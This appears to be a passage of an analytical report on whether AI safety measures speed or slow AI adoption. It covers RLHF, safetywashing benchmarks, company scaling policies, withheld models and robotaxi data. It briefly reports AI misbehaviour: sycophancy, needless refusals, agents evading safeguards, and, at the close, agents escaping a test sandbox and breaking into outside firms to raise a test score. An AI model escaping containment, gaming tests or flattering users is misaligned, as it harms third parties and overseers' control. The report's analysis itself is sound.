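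Alignment training therefore eased one of the limits holding chatbots back. Nielsen is right that a chatbot like Tay could not have won over the public in 2022, but Christiano is probably right that a less sophisticated method would soon have produced an acceptable one. If so, RLHF mainly brought the chatbot boom forward, perhaps by months.

Safety improved much less than use grew. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, so k was about 2 for that kind of error. If ChatGPT improved by a similar factor, its total number of false statements would exceed the old total once use more than doubled, and use grew far more than that. RLHF therefore did not reduce the total, though most false statements do little harm and the extra use brought large benefits.

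Nielsen (2025) makes a broader objection in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the main danger of superhuman AI is the power it would give people to create catastrophic technologies, and that aligning individual models does little about this because others can remove the safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model to give much more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen describes alignment as safety that the market supplies, since companies pay for safety that helps them sell AI. That description fits helpfulness training well but harmlessness training less well, because refusing dangerous requests can lose customers.

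### Safetywashing

If more capable models also do better on safety tests, a company can report progress on safety just by building a bigger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this could happen. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. This score is the weighted average that best captures how the models differ (the first principal component), and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which ranges from 100% for an identical order to −100% for the reverse.

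They counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation with one another of 67.5%.

| Benchmark (higher score = safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
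| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half the benchmarks largely tracked capability. The choice of formula alone could determine whether a benchmark did so, as it did for calibration. Suppose one model gets 60% of its answers right and always reports 60% confidence, while another gets 90% right and always reports 80%. The first is perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also penalizes inaccuracy. It is 0.24 for the first model (0.6 × 0.4) and 0.10 for the second (0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1), so the worse-calibrated model scores better. Across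 language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as presenting capability gains as safety progress. They blame public relations, researchers' need for grants, and a habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research. Safetywashing is close to using safety claims to legitimise speed, because a company can defend a rapid release by citing a safety score that would have risen anyway as its models became more capable.

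These findings don't invalidate the early RLHF results, some of which also used TruthfulQA, because OpenAI and Anthropic compared models of the same size before and after alignment training, so scale could not explain the difference. But the correlations undermine comparisons between models from different years. They also support one of the critics' points, since a test of human preference such as MT-Bench rewards much the same qualities as a test of capability.

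One objection is that a safety improvement still counts if it comes from greater capability. A chatbot that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers, even if its developers were not trying to make it safer. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will improve as models grow, so they advise safety researchers to work on problems that growth will not solve. They add that overall risk can still rise, because models also gain knowledge needed to make weapons. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more troubling for RLHF, because people often reward agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it too flattering, and said that extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

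Ren and others followed their own advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from knowledge. They first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them.

### The tax since 2023

The early finding that alignment training does not make large models less capable held for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. But the training worsened the model's calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities became a less reliable guide to whether it was right.

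The tax has reappeared in some experiments with newer models that reason at length before answering. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained such a model to refuse harmful requests. Training on brief refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by about 31 percentage points. Training on examples that included reasoning lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but it reduced harmful answers by only about half. These simple experiments added safety training at the end, whereas large companies can mix it with other training, as OpenAI did in 2022. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which training on human preferences made a model worse at handling a conversation of several turns about a logic puzzle involving executives' parked cars.

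The tax from safeguards outside the model can be easier to measure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to defeat the chatbot's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, which makes k about 20 for those attacks. They raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. By January 2026, Anthropic had a version that added about 1% to computing costs. Filters like these don't make a chatbot better at its work, so they can speed up a release only if the danger would otherwise have delayed it.

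Safety researchers have reduced needless refusals by improving their own methods. Early safety training taught some chatbots to react to alarming words, so they might refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared two ways of training a model. One taught it either to comply or to refuse. The other rewarded the most helpful answer that stayed within safety limits, such as general information without dangerous details. The second method produced a more helpful model whose failures were less serious. Because both methods were tested on the same underlying model, greater capability cannot explain the result. However, the comparison measures improvement on a problem that earlier safety training had created.

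There is less evidence about where improvements come from for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. If unreliability is what stops businesses from using agents, work aimed directly at reliability could speed adoption more than further gains in capability. Much of that work would be ordinary product engineering, and companies would have a commercial reason to do it whether or not they called it safety.

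## The argument that safety builds trust and trust speeds AI adoption

In June 2024 Elizabeth Kelly told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that "safety breeds trust. Trust breeds adoption, and adoption breeds innovation". Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up that February to test advanced models and write guidance for developers, according to Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety*. Researchers, investors and technology companies have since repeated versions of her argument. Its first two steps concern the pace of deployment, and the last concerns development.

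The effect can shrink at each step from safety to trust, adoption and faster development. Suppose a safety measure persuades 10 of every 100 people to trust a product they had distrusted. If 7 of those 10 were already using it, the measure adds only 3 customers. The added business then speeds up development only if the company lacked money or experience with real users.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

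The idea was older than Kelly's slogan. In a March 2023 white paper, the British government called trust a critical driver of AI adoption, and Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, made much the same argument that July. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States set up safety institutes.

In July 2024 an interviewer at CSIS, a Washington think tank, asked Kelly how she would answer people who thought that being safe meant slowing down. She replied that safety drives innovation, according to the transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She also said that companies had a real incentive to cooperate, because an accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation.

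Kelly needed that cooperation because her institute had no power to regulate. It belonged to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, and Congress had not yet formally authorised it. In Washington AI Network's *U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation*, she repeated the argument that safety builds trust and trust speeds adoption, and pointed to progress on a Senate bill to authorise the institute. She later joined Anthropic.

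In a Brookings commentary, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) extended the argument to poorer countries, where they expected safety measures to attract users and foreign investment. They cite M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone, and say its security reassured users. But Kenya's central bank let M-PESA launch in 2007 with a letter of no objection, years before the country had detailed rules for mobile payments. Many early customers also had no bank account and no other cheap way to send money home. Wiaterek and colleagues add that people in these countries already trust AI because they have benefited from it, which suggests that trust can also result from use. All three work at centres for AI safety or governance, which would have more work if governments took their advice.

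The organisers of the summit series had dropped "safety" from its name by the time it reached Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026) records a panel there whose moderator, Trevor Hughes, noticed a "deregulatory mood" but also saw trust, safety or privacy on about every second banner. Hughes told a story about President Benjamin Harrison and his wife, who in 1891 were so frightened of the new light switches in the White House that they had an electrician work them. He concluded that people won't use what they don't trust, although the Harrisons still had electric light because someone else took the risk of touching the switches.

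On the same panel, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs a civil liberties group, called trust "the fuel of innovation". She said business customers were demanding more from AI because they expected to be the ones sued if it went wrong. Her group campaigns for the kind of regulation she was recommending, and Hughes represented an association of privacy and AI compliance professionals.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for work on both AI safety and faster economic growth. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen argue that neglecting safety can stunt a technology. They write that the backlash after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, led to no new plants coming online for 30 years.

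That is wrong. More than 40 American reactors started up in the decade after the accident, because utilities had ordered them earlier. New orders did stop, but they had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to 2 in 1978, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. The accident made a recovery less likely but did not cause the slump. Berger and Oehlsen are more careful about the danger that safeguards cause delay, acknowledging that ethics boards often hold up low-risk research for months and that environmental reviews now delay clean energy projects.

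### Investors and sellers

The venture capital firm Lightspeed, which owns part of Anthropic, went further than Kelly and called safety "an accelerant" in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025). Its main evidence is commercial. Revenue from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, reached a rate of $500 million a year within three months of launch, which Lightspeed attributes to businesses' trust that the tool will not corrupt their code. Lightspeed also says that Anthropic could not have won a US government contract worth up to $200 million without Claude's reliability.

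The contract is poor evidence because the Defense Department also gave contracts with the same maximum value to OpenAI, Google and xAI, all within about a month in mid-2025. It announced xAI's only days after the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. Programmers may have used Claude Code simply because they liked the code it wrote, and Lightspeed doesn't compare it with an equally capable rival that had weaker safeguards.

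Geoff Ralston, who runs a fund that invests in AI safety start-ups, cites air travel and cybersecurity as proof that trust must come before progress. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he says the $300 billion cybersecurity industry enables the internet economy. The aviation record gives his argument some support, but the size of the cybersecurity industry shows only that online businesses buy protection, and many of them went online long before they had much protection.

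Ralston concedes that profit is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Berger and Oehlsen explain that preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, so no company can charge for most of the benefit, and that competition encourages companies to cut corners. If safety paid as well as Lightspeed suggests, developers would fund enough of it without help from philanthropists. Lightspeed could still be right about a narrower class of risks. A bank will pay extra for software that doesn't damage its accounts, but it has little reason to pay for a model that is less useful to a terrorist.

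AWS, which hosted the 2024 conference, now makes the argument itself. In a blog post on 23 November 2026, its chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote that companies earn trust by building systems that keep outcomes under control whatever is running inside them. *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026) reported that Garman compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which nobody uses as their main protection. He recommended giving an AI agent no more permissions than the person operating it has, and often fewer. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reported that he also urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

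Eight days after the post, Garman announced Greenlight, a service that holds agents to rules a customer writes and the agent cannot change. *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Garman named trust, cost and security as the three problems holding agents back. He had a product to sell, but he also said that acting responsibly might mean halting production of new models while others carried on. He is right that restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do even if the model is unreliable, so a company could use more agents without trusting them more. The effect on sales is harder to establish because AWS is also betting on lower prices, according to AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026).

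### Ng, Vance and the renamed institutes

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025) wrote in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* that the Bletchley summit had slowed European AI development "without making anyone safer", by wasting time on science-fiction fears. He compared "AI safety" to "laptop safety", arguing that a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe and that what matters is how someone uses it. He concluded that people should discourage harmful applications instead of trying to make the technology itself safe.

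Ng, who teaches AI and invests in AI companies, gave no figure for the slowdown. The summit produced no binding rules, and the European Commission had proposed the EU's AI law in April 2021, two and a half years earlier. But Ng did identify a condition missing from Kelly's slogan, which is that the safety measure must reduce harm. Otherwise, the time spent on it is wasted and any trust it creates is misplaced.

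His laptop comparison has held up less well. Ng accepted that the way an aeroplane is built can make it unsafe even with a skilled pilot. According to Bensinger, groups of AI agents have since worked together to breach computer systems and evade built-in safeguards. A system that can do this without instructions from its user is more like the aeroplane than the laptop.

Ng was writing in the week of the Paris summit of February 2025, where US Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Vance, whose administration wanted American companies to lead the world market, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That month Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test models.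 AI use kept growing, which is slight evidence that public confidence in government safety work had not been limiting it. The evidence is slight because few users had heard of either institute.

### Using AI without trusting it

More than a billion people now use AI, although many have doubts about it. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The poll does not directly test whether trust drives adoption, because someone can think AI is developing too fast and still trust a chatbot to draft a letter.

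A 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that the share of programmers using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. Different people answered each year, but a shortage of trust did not stop the growth. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which makes trust less necessary.

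Trust may affect what people use AI for more than whether they use it. A person who lets a chatbot suggest recipes might not let it manage a pension, and a count of users would not show this difference.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT provides evidence from people's behaviour rather than their opinions. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around internet blocks. An official warning about privacy had not deterred these users. OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy information and age checks, which sped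 up access by satisfying the regulator.

### Do worries delay business purchases?

A company that buys AI for its staff or customers has more to lose than a person asking for recipes. Executives often say in surveys that security, accuracy or legal liability is holding them back, but their answers don't show whether they would have bought the product otherwise. The reasons also vary with who is answering. In a US Census Bureau survey of businesses between September 2023 and February 2024, the most common reason for not using AI was that it did not apply to the business, which better safeguards would do little to change.

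The technology advisory firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that businesses would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. Only the last of these reasons is a safety problem.

Security fears did interrupt adoption at one large company. In May 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers uploaded confidential code. Such bans may stop less use than managers think, since almost half of employees in the KPMG survey admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules.

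A better test would track actual contracts. If a supplier added a safeguard or an insurance policy for some customers while leaving the model and price unchanged, researchers could see whether those customers signed sooner or used the product for riskier work than other customers did. Such evidence is scarce. The sales figures that investors publish can't isolate this effect, because they come from successful companies whose products were improving in many ways at once.

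### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis allow a better test because their crashes and growth are both on record. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless rides nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

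Waymo kept its permits. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. By November 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 rides a week.

The comparison supports the argument that safety prevents interruptions. However, a regulator, not frightened passengers, stopped Cruise, and Waymo grew even though most of the public did not trust driverless cars. Early in 2025 the American Automobile Association found that only 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them. A company with a limited number of cars in a few cities can fill them from that minority. Waymo also had more experience than Cruise, and it gained from losing its main competitor.

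Waymo's own safety figures held up as it expanded:

| Data up to | Driverless miles so far (millions) | Injury crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | about 22 | 73% fewer |
| December 2025 | about 170 | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | more than 220 | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271 | 82% fewer |

The first row uses figures that The Washington Times (2024) reported, and the later rows use updates from Waymo (2026). A company's comparison of itself with its competitors deserves suspicion, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that crash-tests cars, reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. In four cities between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo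 robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Over the 50 million miles in the study, those rates imply about 64 Waymo crashes, compared with about 203 for human drivers, a gap too large to be due to chance. Waymo's advantage varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) puts it at 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, on a small sample. Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three in the full 271 million miles.

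Waymo's weekly rides have increased about 50-fold since May 2023 (m = 50), far more than the three- to sixfold difference in crash rates (k). Under the simple model, total harm would have risen sharply, and robotaxis are in more crashes now than when there were few of them. But many of their passengers would otherwise have travelled in a car with a human driver. At the institute's rates, robotaxis reduce the total number of crashes as long as at least 32% of their miles replace human driving (1.28 ÷ 4.06). That share would have to be higher if robotaxis also drew people away from buses and trains.

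### California's freeway ban

Waymo's service was interrupted again despite its good average record. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the construction-zone incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in the other states where it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway service in total.

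Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May because of construction zones. The company told federal regulators in June of more than a dozen incursions into these zones, then resumed service later in the year.

In July, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, had warned against this kind of reaction. He said in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". His advice makes sense for judging overall safety, but Waymo's overall record is little help in judging its safety on freeways, because the human crash rates it uses for comparison are for surface streets. A software fault also differs from one driver's mistake, because every car running that software may repeat it. After a dozen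 incursions and a failed correction, the DMV didn't need to wait for a car to hit a road worker.

Safety now limits Waymo's freeway service in California. The company cannot resume it without proving to the DMV that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Work on that problem would therefore let Waymo expand, as people who compare safety to brakes claim. The same reasoning does not apply to city streets, because Waymo was free to keep operating there and the ban did not change how many cars it had.

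### Why crashes can be counted and most AI harms cannot

Car crashes, like airliner crashes, are hard to hide, and companies must report those involving automated vehicles to the federal government. Waymo (2025) also publishes its mileage by location, so researchers can calculate its crash rate and compare it with that of people driving in the same places.

Even so, the insurance institute's team had the laborious task of analysing 736 crash reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and classifying the written descriptions to match them with crashes by human drivers. The team concluded in *Rise of the machines* that this method would be unsustainable as the number of driverless cars grew.

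General-purpose AI has no unit for measuring risk as convenient as a mile. One conversation may be about a birthday party and the next about a drug dose, so counting conversations doesn't measure how much danger each involved. Any harm usually happens later and elsewhere, after a person has acted on the answer.

Suppose people ask chatbots a billion medical questions a year, and one answer in a million leads to a serious injury. That would be 1,000 injuries, but doctors would see them among many other overdoses and late diagnoses and might never learn that a chatbot was involved. Even a complete count would have to be compared with what would have happened if the same people had done something else, such as searching the web or ignoring the symptom, because some of them would have come to more harm.

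Businesses can count some failures themselves. When an agent deletes the wrong files, it leaves a record, so its owner can work out how many such errors it makes per thousand tasks. This gives buyers good grounds for trusting one product over another, and Kelly's chain from safety to trust to adoption is most plausible for these failures. It is much less plausible when the person harmed isn't a customer. If a criminal uses a model to write a convincing fraudulent email, the victim won't know which model wrote it, or whether any did, and the model's paying customers have lost nothing.

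## AI company safety frameworks and the pace of releases since 2023

In 2023, the leading AI developers began publishing rules about which safeguards a more dangerous model would need, even though customers give them little reason to protect anyone else. In this section, "pace" mainly means how soon a company trains a more capable model. Release is a separate step, because staff can use a model for months before customers see it.

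### What the companies promised

In February 2023 Sam Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond", OpenAI's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately, because OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He also argued that starting early might make progress more gradual, because if developers waited while the world's supply of chips grew, the first powerful systems might improve very suddenly. But he wanted safety to advance faster relative to capability, and thought developers might one day have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

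The following month, Anthropic made a similar case in "Core Views on AI Safety" for working on the most advanced models, arguing that safety researchers needed access to powerful models because some dangers might appear only in them. The company said it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field. Its leaders later said they hoped the industry would enter a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safer.

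Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", a direct version of the brakes claim. They did not explain in the announcement how to measure whether safety was ahead, or what the company would do if safety fell behind.

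### How a safety framework works

A safety framework tries to answer those two questions in advance. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Both follow roughly the same steps:

1. The company defines a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to give significant help to someone with a basic science degree who wants to make a biological weapon.
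2. Its staff and outside experts test whether a new model has reached the threshold.
3. If the model has reached it, or the tests cannot rule that out, the company must add specified safeguards. For biological weapons, Anthropic requires filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.
4. Managers decide whether to train the model further, use it internally or release it.

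The first version of OpenAI's safety framework rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk. The company could release a model only if its rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if the rating was high or lower.

A framework of this kind does not affect the pace of releases until a model reaches the threshold. Above it, missing safeguards hold up the release, so a company that finishes them sooner can release sooner. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a "forcing function" that pushed staff to develop safeguards because they were required for launch. This makes the claim that safety measures let technology move faster true inside the company, provided managers would stop if the safeguards were not ready.

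### Pauses done right, or risk management done wrong

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies in an essay called "RSPs are pauses done right". He thought that calls for a general pause were weak because they rarely included conditions for resuming development. A scaling policy, he argued, set conditions for both pausing and resuming. Companies could accept it more easily because it required little of them until a model crossed a threshold, and governments could later turn it into law.

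Simeon Campos, who runs SaferAI, argued the opposite that month in "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". Established risk management, such as aircraft certification, starts by setting an acceptable level of risk, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Anthropic's policy listed capabilities and safeguards but did not specify what chance of catastrophe would remain once the safeguards were in place. Campos also feared that the reassuring name would lead governments to think voluntary policies were enough.

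Later events supported Campos's point about vagueness. Anthropic admitted in 2026 that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. To find out, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished.

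Hubinger was right that the idea would spread. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish them. But those laws mostly require companies to explain how they manage risk. Hubinger's argument depended most on governments writing the pause itself into law, and none has done so.

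### Revisions to the frameworks

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its revisions. The last row of this table comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Date | Changes and notable provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commits to pausing if the required safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Requires tests every six months instead of every three; widens the exception for rivals' behaviour |
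| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the threshold for automating AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring the next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; says the company remains free to pause |
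| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust that helps oversee Anthropic request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Treats the AI research threshold as met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress |

Anthropic called the change in version 2.2 minor, but made it eight days before first applying that security standard, to Claude Opus 4. A company that writes its own rules can satisfy a requirement for release either by building the safeguard or by changing the requirement. Anthropic did some of each, redefining the security standard and building the new filters.

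The main revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, reduced the tracked risks to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The company said it would deal with political persuasion through its terms of service instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society must help counter persuasive AI but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

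According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. Its previous limit was medium risk, but the change was smaller than it sounds because the old rating already accounted for safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document to show how it complies with new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August its safety page featured newer material on "pacing model development" instead of the framework, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies.

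### What happened to the promise to pause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But the promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

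Version 3 removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to weaken them. It now promises weaker safeguards and will adopt the stronger ones it recommends if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that the new version did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said in the same document that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the promise on the basis of a forecast about its rivals, before anyone had tested whether other companies would slow down if a leading one paused.

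The second reason, less flattering but more convincing, is that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they concluded that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would break. They also worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they argued that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

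*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework revision lets the company change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Under these clauses, a company judges each release by how much risk it adds to what already exists. That is reasonable for a single decision, but small additions accumulate. Suppose five companies each release a model in turn, and each accepts a 10% increase in total risk as negligible. After five releases the risk is 61% higher (1.1⁵ = 1.61), although no company has broken a rule. The New York Central and Pennsylvania railroads escaped a similar problem by slowing their Chicago trains together.

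### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes delayed or restricted models for safety reasons. OpenAI did so as early as 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in stages. The main publicly known cases since then are:

| Model | What the company did |
|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Kept it for research from spring 2022; released a Claude model in March 2023 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Finished training it in August 2022; released it in March 2023 after safety work |
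| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Limited it to a few partners in March 2024 because it could imitate real people's voices |
| First open-weight model since GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Postponed it in July 2025 for more safety tests; released it in August |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Restricted it in April 2026 because of its hacking ability; released a version with extra safeguards in June |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Slowed its release in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking ability; released it in September |
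| New frontier models (Anthropic) | Had paused general release by November 2026 until its filters against misuse improved |

Most of these delays lasted weeks or months. Safety was rarely the only reason, since companies also use the time to fix faults and find enough computing power. The list omits models that companies quietly abandoned.

Mythos best fits the claim that safety measures let technology move faster. It had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and Anthropic gave only selected organisations access. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 followed in June. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5, the model for general use, limits what users can do "in an unprecedented way". Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had not found it easy to work out how to release a model of this class. Safety concerns were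 holding back a finished product, and new safeguards let the company sell it about two months later.

It is less certain whether the safeguards worked. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* judged the cautious roll-out justified but reported that someone apparently got around the protections shortly after the release. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. The Decoder noted that the company had filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June, just before Fable 5 came out.

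In its April risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable with a more capable model, and said that work on safeguards had to accelerate. By the company's own account, then, k was below 1, meaning that each new model was more dangerous than the last, even with its protections.

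Holding a model back from customers doesn't necessarily slow development. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release a model called Model 2, which its staff were using heavily for coding and generating data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Keeping such a model inside the company prevents criminals from using it, but also gives the company's researchers a better tool than anyone else has for building the next one.

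### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of their hacking ability. As at Chernobyl, a safety test had led to an accident. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused part of its model development in response, much as the brakes claim predicts.

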